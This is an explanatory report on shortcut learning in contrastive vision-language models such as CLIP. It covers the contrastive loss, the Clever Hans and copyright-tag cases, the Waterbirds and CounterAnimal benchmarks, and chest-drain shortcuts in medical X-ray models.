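# Shortcut learning in contrastive vision-language models and how attribution analysis reveals it

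## How contrastive vision-language models work and what counts as a shortcut

A contrastive vision-language model is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP can sort photographs into categories without labelled examples of those categories, and developers use its image network as the base for their own classifiers.

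Like other neural networks, these models can reach the right answer by relying on a cue that merely accompanies it, such as a typical background, a logo or a printed word. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or a spurious feature. It works as long as the cue and the answer appear together. Test accuracy tends to miss the problem because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same correlations. Researchers can look for shortcuts more directly with attribution analysis, which divides a model's output among the image regions or internal parts that contributed to it.

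### Two encoders and one loss

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They had first tried to train a network to predict the words of each caption, but this was slow because very different texts can accompany the same picture. So they gave the network the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption. In their comparison, switching from word prediction to matching made learning about four times as efficient.

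A training step starts with a batch of *N* image-caption pairs. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for each caption. A linear projection then maps both kinds of vector into a shared space, where the program rescales them to length one. The dot product of two of these final vectors, called embeddings, is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

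Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $v_j$ for the embedding of caption $j$, and $s$ for a positive scaling factor. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption $i$. The loss is symmetric because it weights both directions equally. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step raises the similarity of 32,768 true pairs relative to just over a billion false ones.

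Any image feature that helps pick out the image's caption from the batch lowers the loss, because the formula doesn't distinguish objects from other features. In a photo of a dog with its name printed underneath, both the dog and the printed name can lower the loss.

The factor $s$ is the inverse of the temperature. Training adjusts it along with the model's weights. It starts at 1/0.07, or about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

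### From similarity to prediction

Zero-shot classification reuses the matching task. The user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and the text encoder embeds the resulting sentences. The image encoder embeds the picture. The model then multiplies the cosine similarities by $s$ and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, the same exponential fraction that appears in the loss:

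$$p(c \mid x)=\frac{e^{s\,u\cdot v_c}}{\sum_k e^{s\,u\cdot v_k}}$$

CLIP uses the template because web captions are rarely a single word and because a class name alone can be ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine). On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. This equals the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on those images.

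The scaling factor makes these predictions sensitive to small differences. Suppose a photograph of a husky has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "dog", 0.25 with "wolf" and 0.20 with "cat". At a scale of 100 these become 30, 25 and 20, and the probability of "dog" is

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{25}+e^{20}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}+e^{-10}}\approx 0.993$$

If the same husky is shown in snow, and the snow adds 0.06 to the similarity with "wolf" and changes nothing else, the scores become 30, 31 and 20, and "wolf" wins with about 73%. At this scale, every 0.01 of cosine similarity multiplies the odds between two classes by about 2.7, so a cue that contributes little to the similarity can decide the prediction. The original 99.3% for "dog" also made the decision look more secure than it was, since the margin in similarity was only 0.05. At a scale of 14, where training begins, the original similarities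 would have given "dog" only 58%.

The other common way to use CLIP is to train a linear classifier on frozen features. A developer passes labelled images through the image encoder and trains a single linear layer on the resulting vectors, without changing the encoder's weights. The score for class $c$ is $w_c\cdot f(x)+b_c$, where $f(x)$ is the encoder's output for image $x$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned from the developer's data. Radford and colleagues point out that the zero-shot classifier is also linear, with weights that come from the text encoder.

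On most of their datasets, the zero-shot version trailed a linear classifier trained on the full labelled data by 10 to 25 percentage points. A linear classifier trained on four labelled images per class matched the zero-shot version on average. Their explanation is that a sentence names the concept, while a few examples fit many hypotheses because one image usually contains many visual concepts. If every training picture of a cow has grass in it, the pictures don't show which of the two the label means, and if the encoder represents grass more strongly than cows, the classifier will probably use grass as a shortcut.

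### Inside the image encoder

Some of Radford and colleagues' image encoders are convolutional networks and others are Vision Transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, or token. An image of $H\times W$ pixels yields $HW/P^2$ patches that are $P$ pixels wide. CLIP's best model cuts images of 336 by 336 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 576 patches per image.

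The network adds one more vector to these, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and collects information from the others. Its state after the last layer represents the whole image, and CLIP projects that state into the shared space.

Each layer has two stages. In the attention stage, several attention heads work in parallel. For every token, each head computes how much weight to give each of the other tokens, then combines their contents in those proportions. In the second stage, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately, as *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) describes. Information therefore travels between tokens only through attention heads. If the class token carries information about a logo in the corner of the image, attention heads moved it there, perhaps by way of other patches. The "Large" model of Dosovitskiy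 and colleagues has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads to search.

Each stage also adds its result to what the token already held and replaces nothing:

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(z_{\ell-1})$$

(The formula leaves out a normalisation step.) Apart from a last normalisation, the final class token is therefore the sum of its starting value and everything the heads and feed-forward networks added to it, so it is sensible to ask how much a single head contributed to a similarity score. Another way to divide up the token is with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

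### The horse, the copyright tag and the cow

The idea of getting the right answer for the wrong reason is older than neural networks. In the early 1900s, a horse named Hans, owned by the Berlin schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, appeared to read and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the experiments that explained the performance.

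Pfungst showed the horse, Hans, cards with numbers on them and alternated between trials in which the questioner knew the number and trials in which nobody present did. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody did. Pfungst then fitted large blinders. Hans answered 89% of the questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he clearly could not. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the taps reached the right number. Finally, Pfungst gave the cue on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind had similar results.

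In a thorough investigation, Pfungst broke the link between the cue and the answer, blocked the cue, and then planted it where it would produce a wrong answer. Each of these steps has a counterpart in current work on vision models.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a Fisher vector model, an older, non-neural type of image classifier, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Its test accuracy was excellent. To see what it based its decisions on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through a model to the pixels. For some horse pictures, most of the score landed on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019),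 the dataset's pictures were collected automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark, and for years neither the benchmark's organisers nor its participants noticed.

Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the decision of a neural network trained on the same data. But the same team later found that this network used a different shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the padding at the image border, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

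In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) group many such cases under the term "shortcuts", which they define as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. As an illustration, they trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the images by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Measuring accuracy on new images from the same source would not reveal which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had learned position. A more everyday example is a network that recognises cows only on grass. Geirhos and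 colleagues add that larger datasets do not solve the problem, because cows do stand on grass most of the time.

Researchers have never agreed on terms for shortcut learning. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities work on the same problem under different names and mostly cite their own members. In this report, a shortcut is a cue a model uses that correlates with the right answer in the available data but fails when conditions change. The Clever Hans effect occurs when a model using a shortcut gives the right answer for the wrong reason, which ordinary test accuracy does not reveal. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, extended the term to pretrained encoders, including CLIP, where a flaw matters more because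 every classifier built on the encoder may inherit it.

### Encoded, used, harmful

The definition of a shortcut contains three claims: that the model encodes a cue, meaning that its internal vectors contain the information; that its predictions depend on the cue; and that this dependence does harm when conditions change. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

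Encoding is the easiest to establish. Researchers train a linear classifier on the frozen features to predict the cue itself, for instance whether an X-ray shows a chest drain. In this role the classifier is a measuring instrument, and the usual name for it is a linear probe. A common score for it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the cue gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. If three images with the cue score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. (Medical papers report the same measure, often as AUC, for how well a model detects the disease. A high value there is good news, while a high value for the chest drain only means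 that the drain is easy to read out.)

A successful probe shows that information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that this information may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in the decision. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses the further risk that more powerful probes may compute features the network never uses.

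To show that a model depends on a cue, researchers have to change the cue in the image, or the part of the network that carries it, and watch the output. Probes and interventions can give completely different results. In an experiment on language models, *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports that a probe identified the model's current task with 100% accuracy, while intervening at a single position in the input transferred the task 0% of the time. Intervening on nearly all the relevant positions together did work, because the model had spread the information across them. So a failed intervention doesn't prove that the model ignored the information, since the researchers may only have intervened in too few places.

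Whether relying on a cue does harm depends on the data as well as the model. Testing for harm requires measuring accuracy separately on images that lack the usual pairing of cue and answer, such as cows on a beach. Some reliance is reasonable. Breast cancer is more common in women, for example, and it may be appropriate for a diagnostic model to use this fact.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, show clearly that models can encode a patient attribute equally well but differ in how much harm results. They trained chest X-ray models to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. One training set was balanced for age. In another, patients with effusion were on average 11 years older than patients without it. The researchers varied how strongly the models encoded age by adding a second output that predicts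 age and strengthening or reversing its influence on training. They then compared models that encoded age about equally well, so that a probe could estimate it with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age in the models trained on balanced data, and by 47% per decade in those trained on skewed data.

Their method tests whether unfairness rises and falls with how strongly a model encodes a patient attribute, across many versions of the model. In a classifier of enlarged hearts, versions with a higher AUROC for reading out a patient's race made less fair predictions. A skin-disease model encoded age strongly and was much worse at spotting acne in older patients, but increasing or decreasing the age encoding made no statistically significant difference to fairness (p = 0.07). A small effect is still possible, but the result suggests that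 most of the disparity had another cause. None of these models was contrastive, but the same reasoning applies to contrastive models. If anything, it matters more for CLIP, because its training rewards encoding nearly anything that a caption might mention.

### Attribution and counterfactual tests

Attribution methods and counterfactual tests give different kinds of evidence about what a prediction depends on. An attribution method divides the score for one prediction among the inputs. In layer-wise relevance propagation, the pixels' shares add up to the model's output. A counterfactual test changes one aspect of the image, for example by removing the tag, and measures the effect on the prediction.

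Attribution has the practical advantage that nobody needs to suspect a shortcut beforehand. Lapuschkin and colleagues were not looking for copyright tags when a heatmap highlighted one. But the tag's share of the score describes only the prediction the model made, and doesn't show what the model would have predicted without the tag. It might have used the shape of the horse and given the same answer. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which uses attribution maps to look for shortcuts in medical images, accordingly describes its evidence as correlational.

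A counterfactual test settles that question, but only for the cue that somebody thought to change. A clumsy edit can also alter more than the cue, and the model may be reacting to those other changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes a general rule for such cases, based on Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions: a claim that part of a model controls its behaviour is a claim about what happens under intervention, and correlations alone cannot support it. The copyright tag is still a convincing case because Lapuschkin and colleagues used both a heatmap and a counterfactual test. They found the tag with the heatmap, then confirmed that the model relied on it by adding it to a picture of a Ferrari, which the model then classified as a horse.

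## Accuracy gaps between groups of real images

Researchers can compare a model's accuracy on images with and without a suspected cue without editing the images or examining the model's internals. If a model does much worse on cows on beaches than on cows on grass, they usually conclude that it relies on the grass. This assumes that the cows on beaches are otherwise just as easy to recognise, which is often untrue of real photographs.

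### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), is a common benchmark for this kind of test. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. Each image shows a waterbird or a landbird on a water or land background, which makes four groups. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

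Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } g}{\text{images in group } g}$$

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on these images with standard training. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points.

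CLIP shows a milder version of the same pattern. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. A water background raised the share of "waterbird" answers by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 points for landbirds. CLIP also classified landbirds more accurately than waterbirds on both backgrounds, so the worst-group figure of 70.1% reflects both the background and a general tendency to answer "landbird".

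Worst-group accuracy also depends on which images are in the worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the smallest Waterbirds group but kept the backgrounds the same, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most training methods. The paper also used a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

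Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of lakes, oceans and forests. This let them split each kind of bird equally between water and land backgrounds in the test set, but results on these composites don't show how often a background misleads a model in ordinary photographs.

### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test set from unaltered photos for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They took animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photos of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed photos that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those where the animal was largely hidden or too small in the frame. Then they labelled the background of each remaining photo by hand, using 14 categories such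 as snow, grass, sky and road.

Wang and colleagues used a single CLIP model to define the groups. It was a ViT-B/32, a small Vision Transformer, trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions. For each animal, they measured the model's zero-shot accuracy on each background, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They labeled photos with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". They kept only animals whose accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones.

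The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Averaged over all classes, accuracy fell from 67.1% on easy photos to 37.0% on hard ones. This 30-point drop is inflated because the researchers chose the groups by this model's own results, so chance differences between backgrounds add to the gap. The results for other models are more informative. The table shows some of them, in percent. Its last column comes from CounterAnimal-I, a second version of the dataset for which the researchers chose the groups by an ImageNet-trained model's results.

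| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
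| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 12.7 |

Every CLIP model in the main comparison was less accurate on the hard photos than on the easy ones, and ImageNet-trained models generally lost less accuracy. The fairest comparisons are between models that do equally well on the easy photos. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 both get about 85% of the easy photos right, but the CLIP model is almost 5 percentage points behind on the hard ones.

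This result was surprising because CLIP had a reputation for robustness, as it does much better than ImageNet-trained models on several harder variants of ImageNet. Wang and colleagues argue that these older test sets overstate CLIP's robustness. Their designers built them around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models, so the images break correlations found in ImageNet. CLIP learned other correlations from web data, which these tests can miss. CLIP's training data may also include some of the test sets.

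To build CounterAnimal-I, Wang and colleagues repeated their procedure but chose the easy and hard backgrounds using the results of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The accuracy drop from easy to hard backgrounds rose from 10.0 to 18.4 points for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, and from 16.5 to 17.1 for OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture. So each kind of model has a larger drop than the other on the test built from its own kind's failures. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP has weaknesses that ImageNet tests miss, but it doesn't show that CLIP is less robust overall.

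Larger CLIP models had smaller drops in accuracy. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.0 points for ViT-B/16, 16.0 for ViT-L/14 and 10.6 for the largest, ViT-bigG/14. More data of the same kind made little difference. LAION-2B is about five times the size of LAION-400M, but training on it made the drop for ViT-B/16 only 0.9 points smaller. More carefully filtered data helped more. The drop for ViT-B/16 was 16.1 points when trained on DataComp-1B and 14.4 when trained on DFN-2B. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset may contain the same biases, and also argue on theoretical grounds that the contrastive objective offers no extra protection.

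Accuracy drops are hard to compare between models with very different starting accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, two chatbots that connect a CLIP image encoder to a language model, and gave them 20 class names to choose from. Their accuracy dropped by 8.3 and 10.0 points, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 on the same task. But the chatbots recognised only 48% and 40% of the easy photos. Relative to accuracy on the easy photos, the drops were 17% and 25% for the chatbots and 17% for CLIP.

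Effective robustness avoids this problem by measuring how far a model's accuracy on hard images is above or below what its accuracy on easy images would predict, given the trend across many models. Wang and colleagues' findings on model size and data quality also held on this measure. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) applied a version of it to 89 models, comparing images that ranked high and low for spurious cues. Training a linear classifier on ImageNet on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder significantly reduced effective robustness. An accuracy gap therefore depends on the classifier as well as the encoder.

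The gap also depends on the wording of the prompt. For the model used to choose CounterAnimal's groups, it was 30.2 points with the single prompt used in the selection, but 23.5 when Wang and colleagues averaged over OpenAI's 80 prompts. They concluded that the selection had overfitted mainly to the prompt and less to the particular model. For a few classes, such as hyenas and beavers, some other CLIP models did better on the "hard" photos than on the easy ones.

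If the gaps come from shortcuts, the easy backgrounds should be more common in CLIP's training data. Wang and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger web collection, for the 100 images that best matched each animal's name and counted the backgrounds. Seventeen of the polar bear images had snow and one had grass. Thirty of the ostrich images showed the bird on the ground and none showed it in water. This pattern held for most animals. Arctic foxes, for example, were an exception, appearing slightly more often on grass (26 images) than on snow (23), their easy background. For such animals, something other than background frequency probably makes the photos with the other background harder.

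### Chest drains

The best-documented shortcut in medical images is the chest drain. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, and the tube is visible on an X-ray. A model can therefore identify many cases of pneumothorax by detecting the tube. But patients with a tube are already being treated, and a model that relies on it may miss untreated cases, which can be fatal.

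Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network trained on NIH-CXR14, an American dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, and the team found an AUROC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUROC of 0.87 didn't show this gap. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so it mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

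Severity could explain part of the gap, since doctors may be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* grouped cases by pneumothorax size and by whether the patient had a drain. It tested CheXNet, whose training procedure was reproduced for the DenseNet-121. CheXNet performed poorly on cases without a drain in every size group, and its performance rose with the proportion of cases that had a drain, so size alone doesn't account for the gap.

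Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, examined predicted probabilities as well as accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 models on NIH-CXR14 and on CheXpert, another public X-ray dataset. Images with a drain consistently received a higher probability of pneumothorax, whether or not the patient had the condition. This is more specific evidence of a shortcut than an accuracy gap. If images with drains were merely easier to classify, a drain should not raise the predicted probability for patients without a pneumothorax.

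Drains also helped explain why such models perform differently for men and women. Among CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. On the ordinary test set, Olesen and colleagues found a significant difference in AUROC between the sexes (p < 0.001). When they balanced the test set so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They concluded that the drain shortcut caused much of the gap, but said that differences in patients' other illnesses might also contribute.

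None of these networks was a contrastive model. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six that were: MedCLIP, BioViL, BioViL-T, MedImageInsight, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP. They classified the X-rays zero-shot, by comparing each image with one prompt that named the disease and another for "no findings". Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many of the flagged cases are real as the model flags more and more of them. Its value under random guessing equals the share of positive cases, which can differ between groups, so they adjusted it:

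$$\text{adjusted AUPRC}=1-\frac{\log(\text{AUPRC})}{\log(\text{share of positive cases})}$$

On this scale, 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect performance. Five of the six models scored higher on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. According to the paper's abstract, all six models showed this effect, but according to its results section, CXR-CLIP did not. That model had an AUROC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, slightly worse than guessing, so its lack of a gap is weak evidence that it is robust.

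#### A closer look at MedCLIP

*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) studied one of these models, MedCLIP, layer by layer. Its image encoder is a ResNet-50 with 16 building blocks. The team froze the encoder and attached a linear classifier to the output of each block and another to the final pooled features, making 17 in all. They trained these classifiers to detect pneumothorax in NIH-CXR14 and, in separate runs, pneumothorax or an enlarged heart in PadChest, a Spanish dataset.

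On NIH-CXR14, the final classifier reached an AUROC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. The gap of 0.028 is far smaller than the 0.17 in the older work, but the two are not directly comparable because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without a pneumothorax by drain. Their drain group therefore contained 1,692 images with a pneumothorax and 10,494 without. AUROC measures only ranking, so it would not change if a drain added the same amount to every score in the group.

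Suppose a model scores a patient with a pneumothorax at 0.5 and a patient without one at 0.3 when neither has a drain, and that a drain adds 0.3 to any score. With drains, the two patients score 0.8 and 0.6. The model ranks each pair correctly, so the AUROC is 1 in both groups and there is no gap. But a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax (0.6) ranks above a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain (0.5). A small gap between the groups' AUROCs is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores drains. To detect this kind of reliance, researchers need to compare images across the groups.

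The PadChest results illustrate the point with scanners instead of drains. Of the 82 pneumothorax cases in the test set, 78 came from Philips machines and 4 from machines made by Imaging Dynamics Company. The AUROC was 0.801 for the Philips images and 0.852 for the Imaging Dynamics images, but 0.875 for all images together. These figures imply that the classifier ranked Philips images with a pneumothorax above Imaging Dynamics images without one at least about 94% of the time, compared with only 80% when both images came from Philips machines. One would expect this gap if the scanner itself raised the score. However, 4 positive cases are too few for a reliable AUROC in the Imaging Dynamics group.

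Pedersen and colleagues also measured confidence, which they defined as the distance between the predicted probability and 0.5. On NIH-CXR14, confidence was low and similar for all groups over the first 13 blocks. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with a pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for the rest. Among images without a pneumothorax, it was higher for those with a drain. The researchers saw this late divergence as a sign of a localised shortcut, because in earlier experiments with artificial cues, small marks such as a red square had affected confidence in later layers, while noise spread over the whole image affected it in earlier ones.

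The curves don't establish that interpretation, although it is plausible. From block 13 onwards, the largest split is between images with and without the disease, which would also appear if the later layers simply detected pneumothorax. Confidence is also measured as distance from 0.5, so predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 both count as 0.3. The curves therefore don't show whether drains made the classifier more likely to diagnose a pneumothorax in patients who had none.

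The classifiers were also poorly calibrated and generally overconfident, meaning that their predicted probabilities did not match how often the disease was present. Shortcuts are only one possible cause. In NIH-CXR14, for instance, pneumothorax appeared in 3.1% of the training images and 10.4% of the test images, and a change like this can worsen calibration on its own.

The team trained its classifiers on NIH-CXR14, where drains and pneumothorax often occur together, so any reliance on drains could come from that training. In that case, MedCLIP's encoder would supply only the information that a drain is present. Sourget and colleagues trained no new classifier, so their zero-shot results are better evidence of what the models learned in pretraining.

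#### How reliable the drain labels are

Both studies relied on automatic labels for part of their data. People had labelled the drains in NIH-CXR14 images that showed a pneumothorax. For the other images, Sourget and colleagues trained a network to detect drains, and Pedersen and colleagues reused its output. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye, they found drains in three that the network had labelled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the labels also look doubtful because the network detected drains in 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax, about two to three times the rates that Olesen and colleagues report for CheXpert. Differences between the hospitals' patients may explain part of the difference, but the network may also have mistaken other tubes for drains. If such errors are random, they mix the two groups and make the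 measured gap smaller than the real one.

Labels made by people also differ. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set. Olesen and colleagues, whose labels came partly from non-experts, found them in 49.5% of men's cases and 42.8% of women's in a sample from the same dataset. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) labelled drains in CheXpert more cautiously. Its drain detector reached an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set of just 60 images, so the researchers kept only the images with very high or very low scores. This should reduce labelling errors, but it may also exclude the patients whose drains are hardest to see.

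### What else differs between the groups

Even with perfect labels, a gap shows only that a model does worse on one group of images than on another. In photographs, other things tend to change with the background. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is perched and may be partly behind branches. CounterAnimal excludes photos in which the animal is largely hidden or too small, but it does not match the groups for pose or viewing angle. ImageNet-trained models also lost between 8 and 20 points on the hard photos. These models may share some of CLIP's shortcuts, or the animals in those photos may simply be harder to recognize. *Spuriosity Rankings* reports that the gaps for individual classes correlate between models (r = 0.69 on average), which has the same two possible explanations.

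Later work suggests that differences in difficulty contribute substantially to the accuracy gap on CounterAnimal. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most of the errors to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar classes. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to separate objects from their backgrounds before classifying them. This improved accuracy on CounterAnimal, as expected if the models rely on the background, but some CLIP models still did worse on the hard photos than on the easy ones. The improvement may also partly come from making the animal larger, because one version of the method crops the image around the animal and enlarges it.

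In medicine, the corresponding problem is case mix. If one group of patients has subtler or more advanced disease, a model can perform differently on that group without relying on any feature that defines the group. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses this by sampling the same combination of findings and labels for every demographic group. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* uses test sets with equal numbers of images in each of the four combinations of drain and disease. This balancing removes recorded differences, but patients with and without drains may still differ in age, posture or other illnesses.

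Comparing groups also requires someone to suspect the cue and label it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that sorting images by recorded attributes misses failures whose cause was not recorded. Olesen and colleagues tried to get around this by grouping images by the model's internal features and inspecting the groups with the best and worst predictions. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, this led them to a cue they had not known about, the cables of heart monitors. Among sampled images without the disease, cables appeared in 95% of those from the worst group and 10% of those from the best. Among those with the disease, the pattern reversed, with cables in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. However, this method can also miss failures. The 2026 paper notes that training encourages networks to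 ignore variation that is irrelevant to the task, so images that fail for the same reason may not be close together in the model's features.

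## Why the contrastive objective rewards shortcuts: theory and planted cues

When a model does worse on one group of real photographs than on another, it's hard to tell whether it relied on a cue or the photographs were harder. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves, since they can then remove it without changing the rest of the image. Planted cues also let them test a prediction that follows from the contrastive loss: once a model has learned an easy way to match images with captions, training does little to make it learn anything else.

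### A number on every picture

Suppose someone prints a different number on every training image and adds the same number to its caption. A model that reads the numbers can match every pair while ignoring the scene.

Take a batch of 1,024 pairs and a temperature of 0.07. Before the model has learned anything, it gives each caption a probability of 1/1,024, and the loss is log 1,024, or 6.93. Now suppose the model encodes only the number, so that the similarity is 1 for matching pairs and 0 for all others. The loss becomes

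$$-\log\frac{e^{1/0.07}}{e^{1/0.07}+1023}=\log\left(1+1023\,e^{-1/0.07}\right)\approx 0.0006$$

The similarities don't have to be this clean. If every mismatched pair had a similarity of 0.1, the loss would still be below 0.003.

Training changes the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss. The slope that pulls a matching pair together is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct match. The value of $1-p$ falls from 0.999 at the start to 0.0006 once the model reads the numbers, which makes the pull about 1,600 times weaker and leaves almost no pressure to learn the scene.

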